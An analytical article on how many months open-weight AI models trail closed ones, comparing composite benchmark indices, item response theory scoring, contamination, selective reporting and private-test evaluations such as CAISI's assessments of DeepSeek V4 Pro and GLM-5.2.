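# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones: benchmark scores against the experience of users

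## Open and closed models, and what "months behind" means

Some of the most capable AI models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Others are closed, meaning they stay on their developers' computers and customers use them through an app or a paid connection. The best closed models have been ahead of the best open-weight ones since at least 2023, and people usually measure the gap in months. For 2026 models, estimates range from about two months to about a year.

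In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI for a general audience, estimated that open models trail closed ones in coding by 8 to 12 months, and treated that as the time defenders have to prepare. The writer Ramez Naam replied that evaluations show a lag of about four months. His number agrees with the average that Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, had published in May from a composite of many tests. Two informed people thus differed by a factor of two or three about models that anyone could try. Anyone planning around the lag has to choose between test scores, which are precise but may measure the wrong thing, and the judgement of experienced users, which draws on real work but is hard to check.

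### What developers publish

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without asking its developer, and can train it further. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

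Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source, though company announcements often blur the two. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a spectrum of releases, from private models to models with public weights, code and data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks AI developers for data and code as well as weights. Time reported that Meta's Llama models did not meet this standard in 2024. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Initiative requires.

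The weights are what matter for the question of lag. Users can adapt a model extensively if they have its weights, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, defines them by their weights alone. A developer also cannot take back weights it has released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this irreversibility among the distinctive features of open-weight releases, along with safeguards that users can remove more easily than a closed model's.

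At the end of 2026 the leading closed models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of an index of many benchmarks. The best open-weight model on the index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best American open-weight model was Ergo, which Amazon (2026) had released two days earlier. Amazon compared Ergo with models including Z.ai's GLM 5.3 (China), Mistral's Large 4 (France) and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

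Chinese dominance of this group is recent. The open models that people argued about used to be almost all Meta's Llamas. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that all the models people had argued about over the previous twelve months came from China. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn review, Chinese models also hold most of the top places for popularity on the site, where developers usually post weights.

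Requiring that a model's weights be downloadable affects the date from which it counts as open. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* already described the model as open-weight and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that they appeared on Hugging Face, but for the twelve days in between, the model was in effect closed. Measuring from the announcement therefore makes the lag twelve days shorter.

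### Benchmarks and other evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that testers give to many models to compare them. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Most statements about lag start from benchmarks because scores are dated, so one can count the months between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it.

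Several other kinds of evidence build on benchmarks or serve as alternatives to them. A composite index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. A held-out benchmark keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. In a preference arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Usage figures show which models people choose when they are paying to get work done. Evaluations on long tasks measure how much a model can finish on its own, often by the hours a skilled person would need for the same work. People who work with the models daily also report their experiences.

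These need not all give the same number, since any lag depends on what is being measured. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face complained to Time that nobody has defined "capabilities", and pointed out that an open model trained for a specific task may beat a closed one at it.

### Lag and score gap

The frontier on a given test is the best score that any released model had reached by a given date. The closed frontier counts only closed models, and the open frontier counts only open-weight ones. Because both count only released models, published lags run from the day the public could first use a closed model. Companies also have private models, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with those.

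The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a score to when an open-weight model first reaches it. If those dates are *C(s)* and *O(s)* for a score *s*, the lag at *s* is *O(s) − C(s)*.

A gap in points and a lag in months are easy to confuse, and the conversion between them depends on how fast closed models are improving. If the top closed-model score has been rising at a steady *r* points a month, a gap of *G* points corresponds to a lag of *G/r* months, so the same gap means a shorter lag when progress is faster. The figures below are invented.

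| | Closed frontier rises 2 points a month | Closed frontier rises 4 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 48 |
| February | 62 | 52 |
| March | 64 | 56 |
| April | 66 | 60 |
| May | 68 | 64 |
| June | 70 | 68 |
| July | 72 | 72 |
| Best open-weight model in July | 60 | 60 |
| Score gap in July | 12 points | 12 points |
| Lag in July | 6 months | 3 months |

In July the best open-weight model is 12 points behind in both columns. Closed models passed its level in January if progress is slow, a lag of six months, or in April if progress is fast, a lag of three. Someone who followed only the lag would conclude that open developers had halved their deficit, even though the gap in points is the same. Conversely, if the lag stays at six months while the pace doubles, the gap grows from 12 points to 24, and a chart of scores will seem to show open-weight models falling further behind.

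In practice, the frontier rises in steps, one release at a time, which makes converting a score gap into a time lag even rougher. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368 on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Ergo at 323. Ergo trailed Claude by 45 points, about one and a half times Kimi's gap of 31, but its lag of 177 days was nearly twice Kimi's 93.

Kimi's lag can also be given as a smaller figure, 64 days. That was the age of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score, when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had arrived. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a strong open-weight model is released. A figure from release day therefore measures the lag at a low point, and release day is when most of the announcements and headlines come.

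The lag also depends on the level of performance at which it is measured. Time reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Raschka puts the same model only 71 days behind closed models at launch. The two figures come from different tests, but they are compatible. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the 16 months measures the lag at its level. By Raschka's measure, Llama had passed that level and reached one that closed models first reached in May 2024. A single release can pass many levels that closed models reached at different times, so an analyst can report the lag at whichever level seems most relevant.

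### Looking back and looking forward

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. It crossed several score thresholds that no earlier model had reached. On 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, the first open-weight model to cross several of the same thresholds. R1 is also 130 days behind in Raschka's index.

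That interval of 4.3 months can be measured forward or backward. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models took to reach the closed frontier of September 2024. The backward-looking lag is how long before January 2025 the closed frontier had been at the level of that month's best open-weight model. Both are 4.3 months, but a chart of lag over time plots the forward-looking lag at September 2024 and the backward-looking lag at January 2025.

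Most people who ask about the lag want the forward-looking one. A government worried about what a new closed model can do would like to know when an equivalent will be free to download. Nobody could have measured that in September 2024, because the equivalent open model had not been released. The same is true of the frontier today. No open-weight model has scored 368 on Raschka's index, so we know only a lower bound on the forward-looking lag for Claude Fable 5.2, and it rises every day. The backward-looking lag can be measured now because it depends only on past dates.

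Averaging the lag over only those recent closed models that open-weight ones have already matched gives too low a figure. If an open-weight model has matched a closed model released three months ago, the lag must have been under three months, but the average leaves out the closed models not yet matched, whose lags will be longer. Statisticians call this censoring. Grouping lags by the date of the open-weight release avoids the problem, because the analyst then measures how long each gap had lasted when a release closed it, and every gap counted is complete.

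The measured lag is therefore the time open-weight models took to catch up with earlier closed models. Using it as a forecast assumes that open-weight developers will close the present gap about as fast as they closed the last one. If they are slowing down relative to the closed laboratories, the measured lag understates how long the next catch-up will take.

### Estimates from 2024 to early 2026

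Late in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about one year, with the lag ranging from 5 to 22 months depending on the task. According to Time, Epoch's researchers compared the benchmark results and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. The lag was this long partly because GPT-4 kept its lead for unusually long. Epoch later calculated that GPT-4 led its composite index for roughly a year after March 2023, while no model since has led for much more than three months. While GPT-4 led, the lag grew by a month for every month that no open-weight model matched it, even though the top closed score did not rise.

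Just before R1, closed models still had a large lead. In Epoch AI's evaluations, OpenAI's o1, the full version of o1-preview, beat Phi-4 by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Phi-4 was then the best downloadable model on these tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* charts open-weight releases using another composite index. The widest lag it shows is for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, which only matched a closed model 9.8 months older. DeepSeek released R1 within a month of V3, and that release alone cut the lag by more than half.

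*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a set of machine-learning coding tasks, describes DeepSeek's R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it had not fully caught up with closed models. Within months OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger closed models, and DeepSeek's update of R1 then came close to them. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. That same month Lambert, who builds open models and advocates for them, estimated the lag at about six months, saw no sign of it shrinking, and thought it would most likely be six to nine months in the future. Open-weight models appeared closer than ever to closed ones on the best-known composite index, but Lambert thought the index was probably at fault.

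## Composite indices built from public benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for measuring the lag only briefly. When a hard test is new, nearly every model scores close to zero, and once models have mastered it, they all score close to 100%. As Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Tracking the lag over several years therefore requires many tests of different difficulty and a way to put their results on one scale. Most of the estimates given so far come from composite indices that do this. Epoch AI publishes one, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests new models, publishes two.

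### From answers to an ability score

Examiners had this problem long before AI developers did, since two students who sat different papers may still need comparable marks. Their answer was item response theory. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of mathematical models that link a trait nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. The simplest version is

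p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the person taking the test, δ is the difficulty of a question, and p is the probability that the person answers it correctly. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. When ability is one unit below difficulty, p is 27%.

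At the start nobody knows the abilities or difficulties. A computer gives them all starting values, predicts answers from those values, and keeps adjusting them until the predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The method works only if some people have taken more than one of the tests.

In an invented example, model A gets 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard test and gets 50%. A's scores put its ability two units above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is three units harder. B's score puts its ability level with the hard test's difficulty, one unit above A, so B should get about 95% on the easy test.

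The formula uses only the difference between θ and δ. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so whoever builds the scale has to choose where zero is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to AI models. Ho and colleagues put whole benchmarks in the place of single questions, because for many benchmarks only a model's average score is available. They also give each benchmark a slope, α:

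score = σ(α(θ − δ)).

The slope, α, depends on how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small improvement can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. If they range from easy to very hard, α is small, and scores rise slowly as models improve.

For the paper, the researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. Epoch AI's current index uses 41 benchmarks and includes only models with at least four results. Epoch AI scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. A single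 ECI score means little, but differences between scores can be compared. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that reducing a model to one number loses information. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall ability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. The single number still predicts most scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Another weakness is that the weights depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count about twice as much.

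### How Epoch arrived at four months

In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May that year, then averaged the results. For each day, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by then and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date.

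To decide what counts as "significantly better", the researchers used a bootstrap, a standard way of estimating uncertainty. They drew a new dataset at random from all their benchmark scores, with replacement, so that some scores appeared several times and others not at all. They then refitted the whole index, which gave every model a slightly different ECI, and repeated this for many such datasets. If the open-weight model beat a past leader in at least 5% of the refits, they treated it as having caught up.

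Each comparison of the two models uses scores from the same refit, which matters because much of the uncertainty seems to be shared. The interval for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 runs from about 3 points below its score to nearly 8 above. The interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro has almost the same lopsided shape, which suggests that scores at the top of the scale rise and fall together, without changing the order of the models.

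Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. The average score gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6 is an example of the lags and score gaps that go into these averages. Moonshot AI released it on 20 April 2026, and its ECI of 151.6 is above the 150.2 of GPT-5 Pro, the best closed model of October 2025. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Kimi's lag on release day was 153 days, or about five months. The best closed model that day was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, 6.1 points above Kimi. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the score gap rose to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by only three days. By 28 May, when the study ended, the lag had reached 191 days.

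### What counts as catching up

Comparing the scores directly gives the lag of 153 days. The 5% rule can make it shorter. If Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5% of the refits, despite trailing it by 2.6 points overall, it would count as level with the closed frontier of December 2025 and January 2026. The lag would then be 74 days, counted from 5 February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which overtook GPT-5.2 Pro.

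Epoch AI reports that the average lag would have been six months instead of four if it had required the open-weight model's own ECI estimate to be higher than the closed model's. Most people who quote the four-month figure never mention this choice.

Six months is probably the better single guess. An open-weight model with few or erratic results has a wide spread of possible scores, so it can meet the 5% rule by winning 5% of the refits against a closed model that is probably better. Poor data therefore makes the lag look shorter, and one can be fairly confident only that the lag is at least about four months. The score gap, which the researchers measured without allowing for this uncertainty, also supports the longer figure. Dividing the gap of 8 points by the frontier's rise of 14 points a year gives just under seven months.

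Comparing the estimates directly has its own weakness, because tiny differences in score can change the lag by months. Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, has an ECI of 148.22, just ahead of OpenAI's o3-pro at 148.13. Kimi's lag is therefore measured from the next better closed model, GPT-5, and is 173 days. If Kimi had scored a tenth of a point lower, it would have fallen behind o3-pro, which was released two months before GPT-5, and the lag would have been 231 days. No benchmark is accurate enough to support that distinction. Averaging over many days and models smooths out some of these jumps, but the lag for a single model can easily be off by two months.

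### Has the lag grown since 2025?

In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the average lag since January 2023 at three months, so *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly. The evidence for widening is thin, because the unrounded October figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and four months is well inside that range. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

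The two studies also averaged the lag differently. The October study averaged over the ECI levels that both groups had reached, measuring how much later open-weight models reached each one. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. This method tends to underestimate the lag because it leaves out the levels that only closed models had reached. The May 2026 study averaged over days, which includes the time spent waiting for the next open-weight release. This change in method may account for part of the apparent widening.

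Changing which groups of models are compared has a larger effect. Epoch AI also used the ECI to compare countries, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months, and never by less than four. This lag differs from the open-weight lag, even though the best open-weight models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, because for much of 2023 and 2024 the best open-weight models were Meta's, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

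### Lags on the Artificial Analysis indices

Artificial Analysis publishes two composite indices, and people sometimes quote how far open models lag closed ones without saying which index they used. The better known is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for the current version, 5.0.1. Raschka explains that version 5.0 groups them into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. Mistral's open-weight Large 4, for example, scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, which averages to 26.

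Artificial Analysis estimates the other index, the Progress Index, with item response theory, so that models released years apart can be compared on one scale. Raschka chose it for his figures of 3 December 2026 because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. He measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back to the first closed model that matched or exceeded its score. This rule makes no allowance for statistical noise and is close to the stricter of the two rules that Epoch considered.

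By this measure, several flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind the closed frontier at launch. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. The best Chinese and best American open-weight models were then about three months apart, nearly as far as the best Chinese model was from the closed frontier.

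Lags look shorter on the Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used version 4.1 of the index in June 2026 and put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 3.4 months behind closed models, level with GPT-5.4. The smallest lag on the chart was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recent open-weight releases trailed by about 2 to 3.5 months.

Those numbers are lower than Epoch's partly because the chart shows only the 23 models, of 324 tracked, that beat every earlier open-weight model, and gives each one's lag on its release day, when the lag is at a low point. GLM-5.2 had a lag of 3.4 months, but it scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

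### One release, several lags

The effect of the choice of index is easiest to see in models that appear on more than one. The ECI column below comes from applying Raschka's rule to the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's May 2026 table.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release on the ECI | Lag at release on an Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 33 days | 71 days (Progress Index) |
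| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 105 days | about 300 days (Intelligence Index v4.1) |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 34 days | 130 days (Progress Index) |

The indices differ on Llama because of another near-tie. Llama is 0.14 points above OpenAI's GPT-4o on the ECI, so its lag is counted from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five weeks after GPT-4o. The indices differ substantially in how they rank the two DeepSeek models against closed ones. On the ECI, R1 is nearly four points above o1-preview, and the first closed model ahead of it is the full o1, which was a month old when R1 came out. On the Progress Index, a closed model had reached R1's level by September 2024. V3 is six points above Claude 3 Opus on the ECI, but version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index puts Claude 3 Opus at least level with V3.

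The likely cause for V3 is the model's age relative to the tests. Version 4.1 uses benchmarks that are hard for 2026 models. Older models fail most of the tasks, so their scores bunch near the bottom and a few lucky answers can change their order. *How far behind is open-source AI?* warns about this for models from 2023. One small model, Solar Mini, was removed from the chart because the index ranked it above several plainly stronger open-weight models of its time.

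Version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index included GPQA Diamond and SciCode, a scientific coding test. Version 5.0.1 has neither. It has new tests such as AutomationBench-AA and a much later version of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models work in a computer's command line. GLM-5.2's Intelligence Index score of 51 on the old version therefore cannot be compared with Large 4's 26 on the new one. The mix of tests matters as much as their difficulty. Large 4 would score 16 if coding and science made up the whole index and 36 if knowledge work and general ability did, so any lag calculated from its total depends on how the index weights these areas.

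The ECI avoids sudden changes of version, but its scores also change because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Epoch AI describes the changes as slight, but for some models they have been large. The score of the first Kimi K2, released in July 2025, rose from 134.8 in the table Epoch AI published that October to 140.6 in the May 2026 table, although the model itself had not changed. Its lag at release was 303 days by the October scores and 207 days by the May scores.

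Saturated tests, on which the best models get nearly everything right, add to the uncertainty in those models' estimated ability. The curve σ is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 100%, so a one-point error in the score moves the estimate about five times as far at 95% as at 50%. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* works through an imaginary score for a future GPT-6. In its simplified version of the ECI, a score in the informative range gives an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4.

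Benchmarks that have become too easy tend to make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Once a closed model and an open-weight one both score in the high nineties, a plain average shows almost no gap. An index based on item response theory instead gives an uncertain estimate of the gap, and under the 5% rule that uncertainty shortens the estimated lag. Harder benchmarks can make the gap visible again, but estimates of their difficulty take time to settle. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet.

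Missing scores can make the lag look longer than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and beat every earlier open-weight model on the Intelligence Index. It had no ECI score in May 2026, so Epoch's averages treated Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model for the rest of the period. If V4 Pro would have scored higher on the ECI as well, the lag for those weeks was overstated. Epoch AI had warned in October 2025 that its estimate of the gap was probably too large because some new open-weight models did not yet have enough results.

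Epoch AI itself is more concerned that its estimate is too low, for two reasons. First, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Second, the index covers only models with enough public results, and the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

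## Tests whose questions the developers have not seen

Most of the tests behind the composite indices are public, so anyone can download the questions and often the answers. A developer can train on them, by accident or on purpose, and can see its scores before deciding which to publish. Held-out benchmarks keep their questions private, which prevents most of this training, and outside testers who publish every result prevent most of the selective reporting. The estimated lag is about six to ten months when the estimate relies at least partly on such tests, compared with roughly two to six months on the public indices.

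### Contamination and selective reporting

Contamination means that a model's training data contained a test's questions or answers. It can be unintentional, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions in code repositories, papers and discussions of earlier models' mistakes. Developers try to filter this text out, but a filter that looks for exact copies will miss a translation or a paraphrase.

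Suppose an open-weight model would get 60% on fresh questions but has memorized the answers to a fifth of a benchmark. It gets that fifth right, plus 60% of the rest, for a total of 68%. If the closed frontier is rising by 2 points a month on this test, the 8 extra points make the model's lag look four months shorter. But contamination distorts the lag only when it raises one group's scores more than the other's. If the closed models had also gained 8 points, the measured lag would be about right.

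Selective reporting can mislead even when every published score is accurate. A developer may run a new model on dozens of benchmarks and announce the results of ten. For example, a model might trail its rival by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across tests. If its developer publishes only the better half of the results, the average published deficit will be about 1 point.

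Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent selective reporting, because a developer could run its own private test and not publish a bad score. Someone outside the company can prevent this by choosing the tests in advance and publishing all the results.

Each use of a secret test also risks exposing its questions, and the risk is greater with closed models. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to a service run by the developer or a partner, which could keep them. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines without the developer seeing the questions. A test can therefore leak to closed developers while staying secret from open-weight ones, which would make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

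### Private and public tests compared

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* is based on *WeirdML*, a benchmark run by the AI researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle. Each task gives a model a small, unusual dataset, and the model has to write a program that learns from it. In one task, the data are sets of 512 points on a plane, some of them noise, and the program must decide whether the rest form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star. The model gets five attempts, and its best one counts. After each of the first four, it receives feedback on its program's output and accuracy. Ihle has publicly described six of the tasks and keeps the details of the others private.

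*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open-weight model had matched OpenAI's o1 models on tests whose questions the developers had not seen.

To find out whether this was true of only one benchmark, Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, collected results from 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. They set thresholds on each, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed a threshold to when the first open-weight model did. If the same two models were first across several thresholds on a benchmark, the researchers counted the interval once. This gave about 110 intervals, which they dated by the open-weight model's release and averaged with a smooth curve.

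In May 2026 the lag was 8 to 10 months on the private tests and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. It was shortest in both groups around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups have no test in common, so one faulty benchmark cannot have caused the trend in both.

These lags are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's or Raschka's. When an open-weight model crosses several thresholds at once, the study also counts the low ones, which closed models may have passed long before. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, adds an interval of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. A reader objected that Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, had already beaten Kimi's score, which suggests a lag of about six months. Ihle agreed that Kimi was less than ten months behind, but replied that it had closed a ten-month gap at a lower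 score. The lag of 8 to 10 months therefore probably overstates how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The contrast between private and public tests is more reliable, because the study applies the same rule to both.

### How much of the difference is due to secrecy

The private tests differ from the public ones in other ways. The researchers checked who ran each benchmark and whether the scores were comparable.

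| | Public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| One independent tester ran every model in the same way | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Some doubt about who ran the models, how, or who has seen the questions | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, FictionLiveBench |

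Developers or users supplied many of the scores on the doubtful public tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, every open-weight score counted as catching up with a closed model was self-reported. The lag may therefore be shorter on public tests partly because developers scored their own models.

Several problems may lengthen the lag measured on private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC-AGI's questions are only "semi-private" because the testers send them to closed developers' own services when testing closed models, and to outside hosting companies when testing open-weight ones. Either kind of exposure may have helped closed models cross score thresholds sooner. Faults at hosting companies may also have lowered some open-weight models' scores.

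The first model to cross a score threshold has often had a lucky run, a form of what statisticians call the winner's curse. The group with more models in the test has more chances of such a run. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open-weight ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross the threshold early by luck.

Missing results are harder to deal with. If nobody tested the first open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold, the lag is measured to a later model and comes out too long. The researchers excluded thresholds where they thought this had made a large difference. They left most of these decisions to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, and overruled it only where they thought it was too cautious about accepting data. They published its reasons so others can check them, but a different model or person might have kept different thresholds.

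The researchers found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three of their reasoning benchmarks are private. Open-weight models may trail on those tests because no developer could train on the questions, or because the models are worse at that kind of reasoning.

Secrecy alone probably doesn't account for all of the roughly four-month difference between the lag on private tests and the lag on public ones. Restricting the comparison to the six tests in the top row of the table would isolate the effect of secrecy better, but with much less data.

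### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates AI models for the American government. In April 2026 it tested the newly released DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

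CAISI estimates a model's overall ability with a simpler version of the item response formula used for the ECI. It compares Chinese models with American ones, but V4 Pro is open-weight and the leading American models are closed, so the eight-month gap also serves as an estimate of the open-weight lag. The table gives the results on eight of the nine tests, leaving out a set of hacking challenges.

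| Test | Questions private? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | No | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | No | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% | 100% |
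| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 94% | 99% |

On the six public tests in the table, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points and beats Opus 4.6 on four of them. On the table's other two tests, it trails GPT-5.5 by 34 and 33 points. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, the model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and its score depends on how many hidden checks the new version passes.

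Part of this contrast arises because GPQA Diamond is nearly saturated, which leaves little room for a gap in points. On that test, GPT-5.5 gives 24 right answers for every wrong one and V4 Pro gives 9, a ratio of 2.7. The same ratio for PortBench is about 4.5, an approximation because the test gives partial credit. The gap on PortBench is nearly six times as wide in points but less than twice as wide by this measure. Saturation does not explain the whole contrast, because the ratio is only 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is also a software test and on which neither model is close to 100%.

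Secrecy does not fully explain the gaps. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 was widest, at 39 points, on the hacking challenges, which are public, although DeepSeek had not reported scores on them. An earlier evaluation suggests that the type of task also matters. In late 2025, before adding PortBench to its suite, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on well-known benchmarks. Kimi beat Claude Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, but scored 56% to Opus's 67% on SWE-bench Verified. Open-weight models can look strong on exam questions and weaker on work that takes many steps, even when every test is public.

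CAISI obtained the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA Diamond and did not accuse it of publishing false scores. The difference between a lag of two months and one of eight therefore comes mostly from the choice of tests. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether DeepSeek chose its tests to make its model look good or had simply worked harder on what they measure.

Ihle said that V4 Pro's result on ARC-AGI-2 could also change the private lag in his study, which had no official score for the model. He agreed that a score like CAISI's 46% would add some intervals of about five months and others of eight or nine. But he was reluctant to use CAISI's numbers because CAISI runs and scores the test differently. For example, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 63%, while the official results gave it about 69%.

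### GLM-5.2 and the developer's claim

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, calling it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placing it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But it rated the model's overall ability as level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4 and only 3.4 months behind.

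GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The 19-point difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Z.ai's comparison with Opus was also inaccurate on a public test, SWE-bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The two models were much closer on the science and mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond and two of the three mathematics tests.

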